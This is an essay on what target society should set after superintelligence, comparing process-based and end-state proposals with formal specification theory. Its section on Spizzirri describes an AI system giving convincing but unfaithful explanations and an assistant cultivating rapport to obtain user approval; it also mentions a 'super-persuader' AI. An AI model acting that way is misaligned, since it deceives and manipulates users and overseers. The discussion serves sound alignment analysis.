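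AI company leaders have mostly described particular benefits of AI, which Forethought considers far short of a full vision for society after superintelligence. Its essay cites Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, Sam Altman's *Moore's Law for Everything*, and remarks by Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. The benefits it lists include cures for disease, better mental health, radical abundance and high-quality education. A society could reach any of these through very different processes, including ones its members would reject.

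#### A definition in terms of expected value

The footnotes define viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A "best feasible outcome" is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and an empty future is worth 0. A society with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 54, so it is a viatopia. A society with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 20% chance of one worth −200 has an expected value of 80 − 40 = 40, so it is not a viatopia, even though it is more likely to do extremely well.

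Suppose a third society is certain to reach an outcome worth 55. It also meets the 50% threshold, but it is not on track for a near-best future. In the same footnote, MacAskill offers an alternative definition for people who doubt that value comes in such precise amounts. It defines a viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The third society fails this version, and so does the first unless 60% counts as very high.

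Viatopia is therefore defined by expected results, although it looks like a process specification. MacAskill lists open options and good deliberation because he expects them to lead to good futures. If a closed society that never reflected had a higher expected value, it would qualify and a more open one might not. Nobody today has the observer's probabilities, so anyone who aims for viatopia has to rely on the lists and assume that the features on them indicate high expected value.

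Process can still matter in itself, because Forethought defines an outcome as the whole history of a society. This matches the wide sense of "outcome" in the literature on Sen. MacAskill's example is a dictator who seizes power and then uses it benevolently. Someone may hold that no history that begins this way could be near-best. But they might still score this history 55 out of 100, and a society certain to follow it would then pass the 50% test. To rule it out, they would have to score the seizure of power more harshly or add a separate ban.

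One reader of the essay asked whether a society should remain a viatopia "all the way down" and never settle on a final answer about how to live. Viatopia would then be a permanent process rather than a waystation. The reader worried that people might otherwise leave it for a vision that seemed grand to them but was narrow. Another reader asked whether a safe and aligned superintelligence would be better than humans at answering such questions. If so, a society could score well on expected value even if its members deliberated little.

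### Directions of change

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe directions in which to move, whereas these other proposals all describe an arrangement to aim for. They assume that superintelligence may arrive this century and ask how this should change the priorities of people who start with very different political views.

Suppose a government gives economic equality some weight X. Under special circumstances Y, such as a huge increase in wealth, it should give equality the weight f(X) instead, where f depends on Y. If f adds the same amount to every X, egalitarians and libertarians should both care more about equality, though they will still disagree about how much it matters. The proposal calls this a "vector field", by analogy with a map that has an arrow at every point. It excludes advice that would be self-defeating if everyone followed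 it, such as "attack each other more" when the new circumstances give each of two rivals more reason to harm the other.

Their twelve desiderata come under four headings:

- **Efficiency:** rapid progress towards safe superintelligence and its benefits; techniques and conditions that keep AI safe; drastic stabilising measures if the alternative is a catastrophic failure of global coordination; and little loss from chaos and conflict.
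- **Allocation:** a share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; "epsilon-magnanimity", which means satisfying many widely acceptable values when this takes only a minute fraction of resources; and enough continuity to prevent unnecessary concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power.
- **Population:** preventing the mistreatment of sentient digital minds; and coordinated decisions about creating new beings.
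- **Process:** decision-makers with wisdom, technical understanding and the ability to think from first principles; the capacity to decide quickly, or else to slow events down; and rules that can adapt.

Epsilon-magnanimity depends on how rich the world becomes. Bostrom and colleagues consider a basic income of $40,000 a year for 7.6 billion people, which would cost about $304 trillion a year. For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, or roughly six doublings. At that level of wealth, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are.

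The authors describe the first three groups as features of outcomes and only the last as features of process. But judging several of the outcome features requires knowing what happened in the past or what would have happened otherwise. Everyone deserves a share of the benefits partly because everyone was exposed to the risk, including, in the authors' example, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would die in an AI catastrophe. Continuity requires comparing people's wealth and influence before and after the transition. Whether a drastic stabilising measure was justified depends on whether a catastrophe would have happened without it.

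The process group leaves out consent and political participation. Bostrom and colleagues regard both as widely valued, but think superintelligence could undermine the reasons for them. They imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A person's agreement would then prove little, and they suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the deal.

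Participation has three possible justifications, and advanced AI would weaken some more than others. Participation can improve decisions by bringing in information, but a superintelligence might already have that information. It can ensure that decisions reflect people's interests, but an AI system might infer those interests without a vote. It may also be valuable in itself, in which case it could remain so even if voters only made the results worse. Bostrom and colleagues ask for a process that can adapt its norms, without choosing among these justifications. Such a process could protect consent more strongly, redefine it or, in some cases, rely on it less.

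### The requirements compared

In the table below, a dash means that the proposal does not include the requirement, though it may be compatible with it. The CEV column covers only the starting procedure.

| Requirement | Nozick's framework | CEV | Long reflection | Viatopia | Vector field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People may leave their community | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Nobody imposes a vision on others | Yes | Programmers may not; an extrapolated majority could | – | – | – |
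| Options stay open | – | Yes, where humanity has yet to decide | – | Yes | – |
| People reflect on their values | – | In the system's predictions | Yes | Yes | Decision-makers need wisdom |
| Low risk of catastrophe | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The arrangement is stable | – | No, people must be able to replace it | Yes | Yes | Continuity and little turbulence |
| The rules can change | – | Yes, including the procedure itself | – | – | Yes |
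| Influence is not concentrated | – | Programmers count no more than others | – | – | Yes, as part of continuity |
| Everyone benefits | – | General aim to help people | – | – | Yes, everyone exposed to the risk |
| Digital minds have protection | – | Left to extrapolated humanity | – | – | Yes |
| Decisions can be fast | – | – | – | – | Yes, unless events can be slowed |

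## Arguments for specifying the process, and objections

These proposals share few requirements, but most of their supporters start by admitting that nobody today knows enough to describe the best future. Other common reasons for specifying a process are that people have a claim to govern themselves, that they disagree about where society should end up, and that any fixed description of a good future will eventually become outdated.

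### Ignorance about good results

The argument from ignorance has four premises:

1. Past generations were confident that they knew what a perfect society looked like, and later generations found many of their visions appalling.
2. People today have no special reason to think they are doing better.
3. If advanced AI brought about a final condition that people described today, it would bring about their mistakes too, perhaps permanently.
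4. People can identify conditions that help a society discover and correct its mistakes without knowing what it will discover.

The target should therefore describe those conditions and leave the final condition open.

Forethought uses the first two premises against utopianism, the view that people should work out an ideal end state and aim for it. MacAskill's earliest example is Plato's *Republic*. The philosopher Karl Popper, writing around the time of the Second World War, read it as a plan to halt all political change, with rigid classes, censorship, and philosopher kings who told the public "noble lies". Classicists accused Popper of misreading Plato and exposed errors in his scholarship.

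Later generations' disapproval is weaker evidence against past ideals than it seems. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that modern values shaped the people who now judge them superior, so that judgment is to be expected. But the argument doesn't depend on later generations being wiser, because past ideals contradict one another. At most one can be entirely right, and the people who held the others were just as confident.

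Popper's own objection to utopias was mainly about method. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he used "utopian engineering" for attempts to remodel a whole society according to a blueprint. He argued that changes on that scale have unintended consequences, and that when many institutions change at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect. Planners also need enormous power to carry out a blueprint, and governments with that much power tend to suppress the criticism planners need to notice their errors. Planners also try to change people who don't behave as the plan requires.

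Popper's alternative was "piecemeal engineering", in which a government picks a concrete problem such as unemployment, changes one institution, watches what happens and adjusts. He compared this to how engineers improve a machine through small changes to existing models, and to how scientists test theories and discard the ones that fail.

The futurist Kevin Kelly offers a more hopeful version of the same idea. In 2011 he coined the word "protopia" for a future that gets slightly better each year, perhaps by 1 or 2%. He calls it "more a direction than a destination". Over a century, improving by 1% a year multiplies the starting level by about 2.7, and improving by 2% a year multiplies it by about 7.2. Kelly rejects utopia partly because people keep changing their minds about what matters most, and because a utopia designed for one person would feel like a prison to someone else.

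Kelly admits that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding. If a nuclear war destroyed nine-tenths of what people had built, growth of 1% a year would take about 231 years to restore it. Piecemeal engineering has the same weakness, because people must survive a mistake to learn from it.

MacAskill has a different objection to protopianism, which is that solving urgent problems one by one does not settle which should come first. He expects the transition to superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. Governments might have to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to invest in wisdom, security and coordination. Protopianism may also favour quick wins over the long term. Forethought compares it to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always takes whichever small step improves on the current position and so stops at the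 top of the first hill, even if there is a much higher one elsewhere.

MacAskill therefore prefers viatopia to both the blueprint and the series of small repairs. MacAskill (2025) adds in *Better Futures* that a utopia can also be too modest. People asked to picture one might describe their own society without its worst flaws. That would be better than today, but the gain might be small compared with the remaining gap to the best feasible futures.

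#### Judging a process by its results

Anyone who prefers one process to another because it finds better answers must already have some idea of what a better answer is. Popper's engineers have to recognise their mistakes before they can learn from them. If a city tries longer school days, and exam results improve but the children become less happy, the trial's success depends on what schools are for.

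Popper, Kelly and MacAskill each have a standard for judging results. Popper thought the most urgent aim of public policy was to reduce suffering, and that one person's pleasure could never outweigh another's pain. Kelly measures progress mainly by the growth in people's options. He needs a measure like this because he wrote in his original post, *Protopia*, on The Technium, that a protopia contains as many new problems as new benefits. MacAskill defines viatopia by the expected value of the futures it may lead to.

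Defenders of process can reply that a partial view of good results is enough. People can tell that a famine is a failure even if they cannot rank the societies where everyone has enough to eat. Popper thought misery was easier to identify than happiness because everyone knows it from experience, whereas new forms of happiness are theoretical. A partial view can rule out many processes, though it will not help to choose between two that both prevent famine.

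This reply is sound, but it limits what the argument can prove. If a process matters only because it helps find good results, a better method could replace it, just as an accurate prediction could replace a vote. Ignorance would then no longer be a reason for humans to keep deliberating.

### Consent and self-government

People who value self-government for its own sake would still have a reason to specify the process. They hold that people are entitled to a say in the arrangements they live under, even if it doesn't improve them. As the example of the vote and the decree showed, the final condition can be the same with or without that say, so a target that describes only the final condition leaves out whether people had the say they are owed.

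Popper defended democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, not because he thought political participation had value in itself. Suppose an AI system could identify corrupt and incompetent officials and replace them more reliably than voters do. Popper would presumably have asked who could remove the AI system. If the answer were good enough, he would have had little reason to insist on elections. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would think the voters had lost something important even then.

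In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished political questions from technical ones, which can be "settled by experts or machines". As machines become able to settle more questions, it matters more who decides which questions are technical. A rise in water charges may look technical to a city's accountants but political to the residents who pay. If self-government matters in itself, the residents should have a say in whether the rise is treated as a technical or a political question.

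The obvious objection is that a fair process can end in disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a majority can ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. Suppose 60 residents would each gain 1 point from a ban, and 40 would each lose 10. The ban passes 60 to 40 and, if points are comparable between people, leaves the residents 340 points worse off in total.

Some of those affected by a process cannot vote, so it could treat them terribly even with the consent of every human being. Past moral progress often came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Developers might also design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, although it may still be wrong to keep them in it.

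One might reply that a process with such results was never fair, and that a fair one would give minorities a veto and appoint guardians for animals. But anyone who adds these protections because of the results they prevent is in effect putting limits on results. One could also accept whatever a fair process produces. That seems reasonable when the only people harmed are those who agreed, as when monks choose a life of poverty, but it is much less reasonable when a majority votes to make its neighbours poor.

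Anyone who values self-government has a reason to forbid decisions that would end or endanger it, such as a vote to make one family rulers forever or a gamble that risks human extinction. These limits rule out some of the worst disasters without a separate theory of good results. They would still allow a stable democracy that tortures animals, so anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a further limit.

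### Agreement on the next steps

Another argument starts from disagreement:

1. People disagree deeply about the best final condition of the world.
2. They agree much more about what to do next.
3. A target that people can agree on is easier to adopt peacefully and less likely to start a fight over who controls AI.

On this argument, the target should consist of the agreed next steps and a way of choosing later ones.

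Popper thought it was easier to agree on fighting suffering than on increasing happiness, and listed poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease as evils that everyone recognises. Forethought cites Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretopia", which adds an economic reason to cooperate. If AI can make the world vastly richer, most people have more to gain from ensuring this happens than from fighting for a larger share. For example, a group that kept a 1% share of an economy as it grew a hundredfold would have as much as the entire economy produces today.

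*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes agreements on a smaller scale. The people with a stake in an AI system would negotiate norms for its role, and different systems would follow different norms. A priest and an atheist could agree on how a medical assistant should handle patients' records, even though they may never agree on what makes a good life.

The second premise is doubtful for AI. People already disagree about the next step, including whether to speed up or slow down. One reader of Forethought believed that most people were unwilling or unable to discuss the future productively, and that hoping for a useful consensus was itself utopian.

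#### Whether moral views converge

Even where people agree today, the agreement may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

People with very different values agree on health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With advanced technology and plenty of resources, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second might consider worthless. If each ranked possible improvements, the top items might match, but the rankings would eventually diverge, and one person's best future might rule out the other's.

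Present moral agreement is also weak evidence that people would still agree after much more reflection, because little reflection has taken place so far. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres are still close together, whichever directions they choose, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. Some agreement also comes from outside pressure. For example, most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it in 1890 after pressure from the US government.

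The spread of liberal and democratic values over recent centuries might suggest that reflection leads people towards the same values, but MacAskill and Moorhouse consider other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that industrialised first and won wars held them, or because such values help industrial economies grow. If the economic explanation is right, the trend might not continue once human labour loses its economic value.

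AI advisers could correct factual errors and faulty reasoning, which would remove some disagreements. But people may choose advisers who share their basic beliefs, as politicians do, or ignore the advice. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers instead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would converge on the same moral view, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth would probably seem alien to most people. They might learn it without acting on it, or avoid learning it in case it changed what they wanted. If there are no such facts, people who reflect in different ways from different starting points have little reason to reach the same view. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are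 best, including kinds that nobody has ever had.

#### Trade without agreement

People who never agree may still be able to trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable future that resembles the present without its flaws, while a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the small group took every other reachable galaxy, both could get nearly everything they wanted. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through the arguments about convergence and trade, he now puts it at 5 to 10%.

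Trade helps less when both sides want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. Two people who care most about worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than they have to offer an environmentalist. Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

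Agreement on a process may also disappear once people can predict its outcome. A party with 55% support has a reason to favour majority rule, while a party with 20% has a reason to demand unanimity. Adopting the rules before anyone knows who will benefit could help, but only if the eventual losers cannot overturn them.

The argument also doesn't specifically favour process requirements. Several of the evils on Popper's list, such as poverty and disease, are conditions observable on a single day. If people agree more readily that nobody should starve than they do on a voting system, then there is a stronger case for including a ban on starvation in the target than for including a voting system.

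### Descriptions that stop fitting

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that optimising for a formal description of human values cannot by itself keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable. Spizzirri gives three reasons: facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose; values such as liberty and equality often have no common scale, so no single ranking can represent them completely; and any fixed description will fail to fit situations that the AI system itself creates, which Spizzirri calls the "extended frame problem".

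The extended frame problem is most directly relevant to the choice between specifying an end state and specifying a process. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later, the system becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, and the original description does not distinguish the two. More human ratings would not solve the problem, because raters cannot reliably tell which explanations are faithful.

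If concepts keep splitting like this, a description of a good end state may become ambiguous long before anyone reaches it. A society that can revise its concepts could decide what it wants from transparency when the difference starts to matter. This is a reason to specify how people make such decisions instead of trying to anticipate them all.

Spizzirri proposes a different process, in which an AI system develops values through interaction instead of receiving them from its designers. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* similarly proposes that, for systems whose aims change over time, designers specify a function that guides those changes instead of the aims themselves. Both proposals concern how an AI system acquires its goals, but the part of the argument based on the extended frame problem applies just as well to a written target for society.

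But a process specification is also a fixed text, and the senses of its concepts can also stop coinciding. Spizzirri's other example is consent, which is a process requirement. An assistant that needs its users' explicit approval may learn to build emotional rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to assist. Those users may then approve actions they would otherwise have refused. The assistant has obtained consent in the sense of explicit approval, but perhaps not in the sense of a free decision.

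A text that specifies who decides, but not what they decide, may depend on fewer such concepts. For example, a constitution might allow two-thirds of the residents to amend any article. That rule would still work after many changes in what people want, but it depends on the meaning of "residents". If one resident makes a thousand digital copies of herself, it is unclear whether she and her copies should have one vote or 1,001 in total. A mistake in deciding who counts as a resident could affect every later amendment.

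Spizzirri also rejects the suggestion that developers could keep updating a description of values. Each update would raise the same problems, because the system's own operation would keep changing the target. Anyone who uses this argument to support specifying a process faces a dilemma. If repeated revision can keep a description adequate, then people can revise an end-state target as well, and if it cannot, a process of revision does not solve the problem either.

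Spizzirri accepts that a process-based approach must still specify things such as training environments and success criteria, but argues that researchers can observe and manage the risks of a developmental process, whereas the failures of a complete specification are built into the task. The paper leaves experimental support for this argument to later work. Spizzirri also concedes that checking whether values have genuinely emerged is at least as hard as checking specified values.

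What the argument does support is letting people revise the target, whether it describes an end state or a process.

### The case for an end state

End-state requirements are often easier to check than process requirements. Inspectors can find out whether children in a country still die of measles. They would find it much harder to establish whether ten years of public deliberation let the better arguments win, or whether people could have rejected a plan they approved. This advantage shrinks for distant end states, because it may be too late to correct anything by the time anyone can check them.

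Officials can also follow a procedure without achieving anything. A council required to consult residents before each decision can hold hundreds of meetings and publish all the minutes while the water remains undrinkable. Meetings alone would not meet a target of clean water. But people in charge of meeting an end-state target may use force or deception to reach it. Popper feared in particular that planners would treat the misery of one generation as a means to the happiness of later ones.

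MacAskill's argument against protopianism, that we need priorities, is another point in favour of specifying results. Suppose that delaying a powerful AI system by one year would cause 10 million deaths, because cures would arrive later, but would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction would prevent 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. A target that gives equal weight to every life favours the delay, while a requirement to decide through fair deliberation favours neither option until the deliberation ends. But an end-state target helps only if it includes weights, so "no disease and no extinction" would not settle the question.

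MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that if only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, society would need extraordinary luck to reach one without anyone aiming for it. This kind of reasoning has exceptions, since natural selection produced wings although no animal was trying to evolve them, and sailors who care only about their wages can still bring a ship to the right island. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that self-interest and other motives match the good closely enough. Their argument gives people a reason to care about results, but not to write them down today, since people can aim for whatever turns out to be best.

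An end-state specification can also be a short list of results to avoid instead of a description of utopia. Ignorance is a strong objection to a detailed blueprint but a much weaker one to such a list, because a generation that is wrong about the ideal economy may still be right that nobody should starve.

### Pure and mixed targets

Under a pure process target, any result is acceptable if the process meets the requirements. Of the four arguments, only the one from self-government supports such a target, and it is most convincing when everyone affected has consented. Decisions about advanced AI will rarely meet that condition, because they may affect future generations, animals and digital minds.

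The arguments from ignorance and disagreement support a mixed target, which combines process requirements with some limits on results. If the process is meant to find good results, people need at least a rough standard for judging it. If the aim is agreement, some results are among the easiest points to agree on. The argument from changing circumstances supports adding a rule for amendments, which either an end-state target or a process target could include.

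A mixed target must also specify what happens when its parts conflict. If a city's residents vote freely for a policy that will cause a famine, an AI system cannot both respect the vote and prevent the famine.

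## When process requirements contradict one another

Respecting every vote and preventing every famine conflict only if people vote for a policy that causes one. Other requirements conflict whatever people do. Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of its water supply. Its instructions could conflict in four ways:

- No course of events meets them all. The system must build a dam that floods a valley, and the valley must stay dry forever.
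- Some course of events meets them all, but no policy is sure to. The system must build the dam eventually, but only once every resident agrees, and they may never agree.
- A policy is sure to meet them all except in certain circumstances. The system must consult residents for 30 days before opening a floodgate, and must open it before the river overflows. It can do both unless the river rises within 30 days.
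- A policy is sure to meet them all, but only by doing nothing. The system must never repair a household's pipes without consent, and must never contact a household, in case it influences people. If households consent only when asked, the pipes stay broken.

### What is possible and what a policy can guarantee

A set of requirements is satisfiable if some possible course of events meets all of them. It is guaranteeable, or "realizable" in computer science, if some policy meets all of them whatever other people and nature do. A guaranteeable set is always satisfiable, because following the policy produces a course of events that meets it. But a satisfiable set may not be guaranteeable. For example, the dam that needs everyone's agreement can be built if everyone agrees, but no policy can guarantee that they will.

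Researchers who wanted computers to write programs from specifications at first missed this difference. They wrote the specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) recounts that around 1981 Wolper and Emerson each concluded that a specification is realizable whenever it is satisfiable. Their programs were acceptable only if the environment, meaning everything around the program, cooperated fully. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) treated the environment as an adversary instead. According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), the earlier attempts had ignored this adversarial role.

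A specification can fail because it is inconsistent, for example if it requires a signal to be both on and off. In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper warn of a subtler danger, "specifying the behavior of part of the universe outside the implementor's control". They describe a specification as a game between the system and its environment, which the system wins if the resulting history is acceptable. The specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy.

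They also prove that, apart from some artificial cases, one side or the other always has a winning strategy. So if no policy guarantees a set of requirements, people and nature have a fixed way of responding that defeats every policy, even if the system knows the response in advance. Suppose the AI system must correctly announce at noon how a resident will vote that afternoon. A resident who always does the opposite of what the system announces will defeat it, even if the system knows she does this. This example adapts one from *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019).

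Checking whether requirements can be guaranteed can take far more computation than checking whether they are consistent. For specifications in temporal logic, the worst case grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2^(2ⁿ), which exceeds four billion when n is 5. Pnueli says this result discouraged research for a long time. Bloem and colleagues later found a useful class of specifications for which the computation grows only with the square of the number of states.

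### "Never" and "eventually"

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguish two types of requirement on a single history. They call them safety and liveness properties.

A "never" requirement (safety) forbids some bad event, such as the system flooding the valley. If a history breaks the requirement, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair the violation.

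An "eventually" requirement (liveness) calls for some good event, and it can still be met whatever has happened so far. For example, a system required to eventually build a dam could still do so after a thousand years without one.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement on single histories combines a "never" part with an "eventually" part. For example, "no construction until the residents vote, and they do vote" forbids construction before the vote and requires that the vote eventually happen. The result does not cover branching requirements, such as "residents could have voted no".

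A "never" requirement can't require that something eventually happen, so an AI system can easily meet a list of only "never" requirements by doing nothing. Sometimes that is the only way to meet the list, as with the broken pipes. Either of those two requirements alone would allow repairs, since the system could ask first under one and repair without asking under the other. If the city adds "the system eventually repairs every broken pipe", the system can no longer comply by doing nothing, and the three requirements contradict one another if households consent only when asked.

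Without such an addition, the designers may not notice the problem. Kress-Gazit and Torfah point out that software for generating programs reports when it cannot meet a specification, but returns a program as usual when the specification leaves out something important. They describe an arbiter, a component that shares one resource between two processes. The arbiter must eventually grant every request and never grant both processes access at once. A program can meet this specification by alternating between the two processes forever and ignoring their requests.

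Designers can test for this kind of gap by adding a scenario they want to allow and checking whether the specification becomes unsatisfiable. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) describes this use of satisfiability checks. For the city's system, the scenario could be "the system repairs at least one pipe".

Doing nothing does not meet every "never" requirement. Alpern and Schneider mention the requirement that a number differ in any two successive states, which a system would break by standing still. An idle system would also break the requirement "No resident ever goes without water" if a water main burst. Inaction is a safe way to comply only if the requirements restrict what the system does, not what happens to people.

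A deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happen into a requirement that something never happen. If the system must build the dam within ten years, the event that must never happen is the tenth year ending without a dam. Without a deadline, there is no particular moment at which the system has violated the requirement.

For the same reason, two "eventually" requirements can contradict each other without anyone being able to observe a failure. Suppose the council promises one group that from some date onwards the water will always contain fluoride, and promises another group that from some date onwards it never will. Each promise remains achievable at every moment, but the council can't keep both. It could alternate forever while assuring each group that its promise will be kept later.

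### Keeping every option open and choosing one for good

Suppose a city can turn a valley into either a reservoir or a nature reserve. One requirement is that both options stay reachable forever. Another is that the city eventually makes one option permanent, which rules out the other.

These requirements strictly contradict each other. Once the city makes the reserve permanent, no possible future contains the reservoir, but keeping every option reachable forever requires that some possible future still does.

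To put this in symbols, let h stand for everything that has happened up to some moment. Write h ≤ k if k is h itself or a possible later stage of it, and In(x, k) if option x is in force at k. There are at least two options, and:

1. Open options: for every stage h that the city actually reaches and every option x, there is a k with h ≤ k and In(x, k).
2. Permanent choice: the city actually reaches a stage m such that, for one option a, In(a, k) holds for every k with m ≤ k.
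3. Exclusion: if a and b are different options, In(a, k) and In(b, k) never both hold.

Let b be any option other than a. The open-options requirement, applied at stage m, implies that In(b, k) holds for some k ≥ m. The permanent choice implies that In(a, k) also holds. But under exclusion, a and b are never in force together, so no course of events meets all three conditions.

The proof depends on "permanent" meaning that no possible future undoes the choice. If the city keeps the reserve forever but could build the reservoir at any time, every option stays reachable and there is no contradiction. There is also no contradiction if the permanent choice rules out no options. For example, a permanent right to clean water is compatible with both the reservoir and the reserve.

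A time limit on the open-options requirement removes the contradiction. Suppose every option must stay reachable at every stage before year 50, and the city makes its permanent choice in year 50. The proof fails because the open-options requirement no longer applies at stage m. If the city controls the valley, it can guarantee that it meets both requirements by leaving the valley alone for 50 years and then choosing.

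An outcome can be reachable even if the residents can't bring it about themselves. If only the AI system could build the reservoir, and it might refuse, some possible future still contains the reservoir. Alur et al., in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, study whether one side can guarantee a result whatever the other side chooses. People who want to keep options open presumably want the residents to have this stronger ability. The contradiction still holds under this stronger requirement, because anything the residents can guarantee is also reachable.

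#### Optionality and stability in published lists

Forethought's provisional list for viatopia includes both "preserving optionality" and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn viatopian structures. These requirements don't strictly contradict each other. The first covers a wide variety of possible futures, not all of them, and structures that are hard to overturn may still be possible to overturn. Viatopia is also meant to be temporary, which implies a time limit.

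The two conditions still conflict, because some possible futures lack the structures that stability is supposed to protect. Suppose many people come to believe that the best society is one in which everyone obeys a single religious teacher and public debate ends. Protecting public debate makes that future harder to reach. Applying optionality to where society ends up and stability to how it decides resolves the conflict for the reservoir and the reserve, but not for people whose ideal society includes a particular way of making decisions.

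The reader who suggested a viatopia "all the way down" would remove the time limit. Society could still settle on a way of life and keep it forever, but could never make an exclusive choice irrevocable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's desiderata contain a similar tension between drastic stabilising measures and adaptable rules, though it arises only when the alternative to those measures is catastrophe.

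### A rule that every rule must stay revisable

Someone who worries about permanent mistakes might require every rule to stay revisable. Does this requirement apply to itself?

The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that no amending clause could amend itself without contradiction. Suber, in *Self-Application*, simplifies his argument. Suppose a constitution says that an amendment is valid if and only if three-fourths of the states ratify it within seven years. The states want to change this to two-thirds within five years. The old clause would accept an amendment that 80% of the states ratified in six years, and the new one would not. The new clause would accept one that 70% ratified in four years, and the old one would not. Ross's argument then runs as follows:

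1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-fourths of the states ratify it within seven years.
2. Three-fourths of the states ratified the new clause within seven years.
3. So the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the states ratify it within five years.

Ross considers the inference invalid because its conclusion contradicts the first premise. One could object that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Ross answers that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old clause must remain among the premises.

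The philosopher Peter Suber accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it makes the amendment unlawful. Suber (1990) reports in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* that 47 of the 50 US states have amended their own amending clauses, and that no court has ever struck down such an amendment for any reason. This evidence is enough for choosing a target, whether or not Ross's logic is right. A set of requirements can be satisfied if some course of events meets it, and many actual histories include a change to the rules about changing rules.

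The harder problem is whether people may use the power of revision to abolish that power. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power to make law. Whoever holds "self-embracing" power can irrevocably limit it, while whoever holds "continuing" power cannot, and so always keeps it.

If the residents have self-embracing power, they can repeal the requirement that every rule stay revisable and then make some other rule permanent. They may never do this, so the requirement can be met, but an AI system that respects their decisions can't guarantee that it will be. If they have continuing power, the system can guarantee that every other rule stays revisable, but only because the requirement itself is permanent, so it has to include an exception for itself.

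Suber argues that law can tolerate paradox but not immutable rules, even rules meant to protect democracy. He finds that courts typically approve changes to self-entrenched rules, which forbid their own amendment. But his evidence comes from legal systems in which people decide what counts as law. If an AI system enforced a self-entrenched rule literally, there might be no judge able to overlook it.

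### A permanent answer, consent and no steering

Conflicts over guarantees can be hard to see because each requirement looks modest. As an illustration, suppose the residents disagree about whether the valley should become a reservoir or a reserve, and the AI system is able to persuade or override anyone. The city wants three things:

- (a) The question eventually gets a permanent answer.
- (b) No answer becomes permanent while anyone objects to it.
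- (c) The AI system does not steer anyone's view.

The system can guarantee any two of them.

| Guaranteed | What the system does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| (a) and (b) | Persuades every objector, then makes the answer permanent | (c), if anyone objects |
| (a) and (c) | Makes one answer permanent despite the objections | (b), if anyone objects |
| (b) and (c) | Waits for the objections to end without its help | (a), if they never end |

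All three requirements can be met together if people come to agree on their own. For example, the residents might argue among themselves for three years, all come to prefer the reserve, and then ask the system to make it permanent.

No policy can guarantee all three requirements. Suppose one resident objects to the reservoir, another objects to the reserve, and neither would ever change their mind unless the system steered them. A policy that satisfies (c) doesn't steer them, so both keep objecting. If the policy also satisfies (b), neither answer ever becomes permanent, so (a) fails.

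This has the same structure as an example from Kress-Gazit and Torfah. Their arbiter must eventually grant every request, but must never grant one while an access signal is off, and it does not control the signal. If a request arrives and the signal then stays off forever, no arbiter can meet both requirements. In the valley, the residents' agreement corresponds to the signal. A system that could switch the signal on could guarantee success, but (c) forbids it from doing so.

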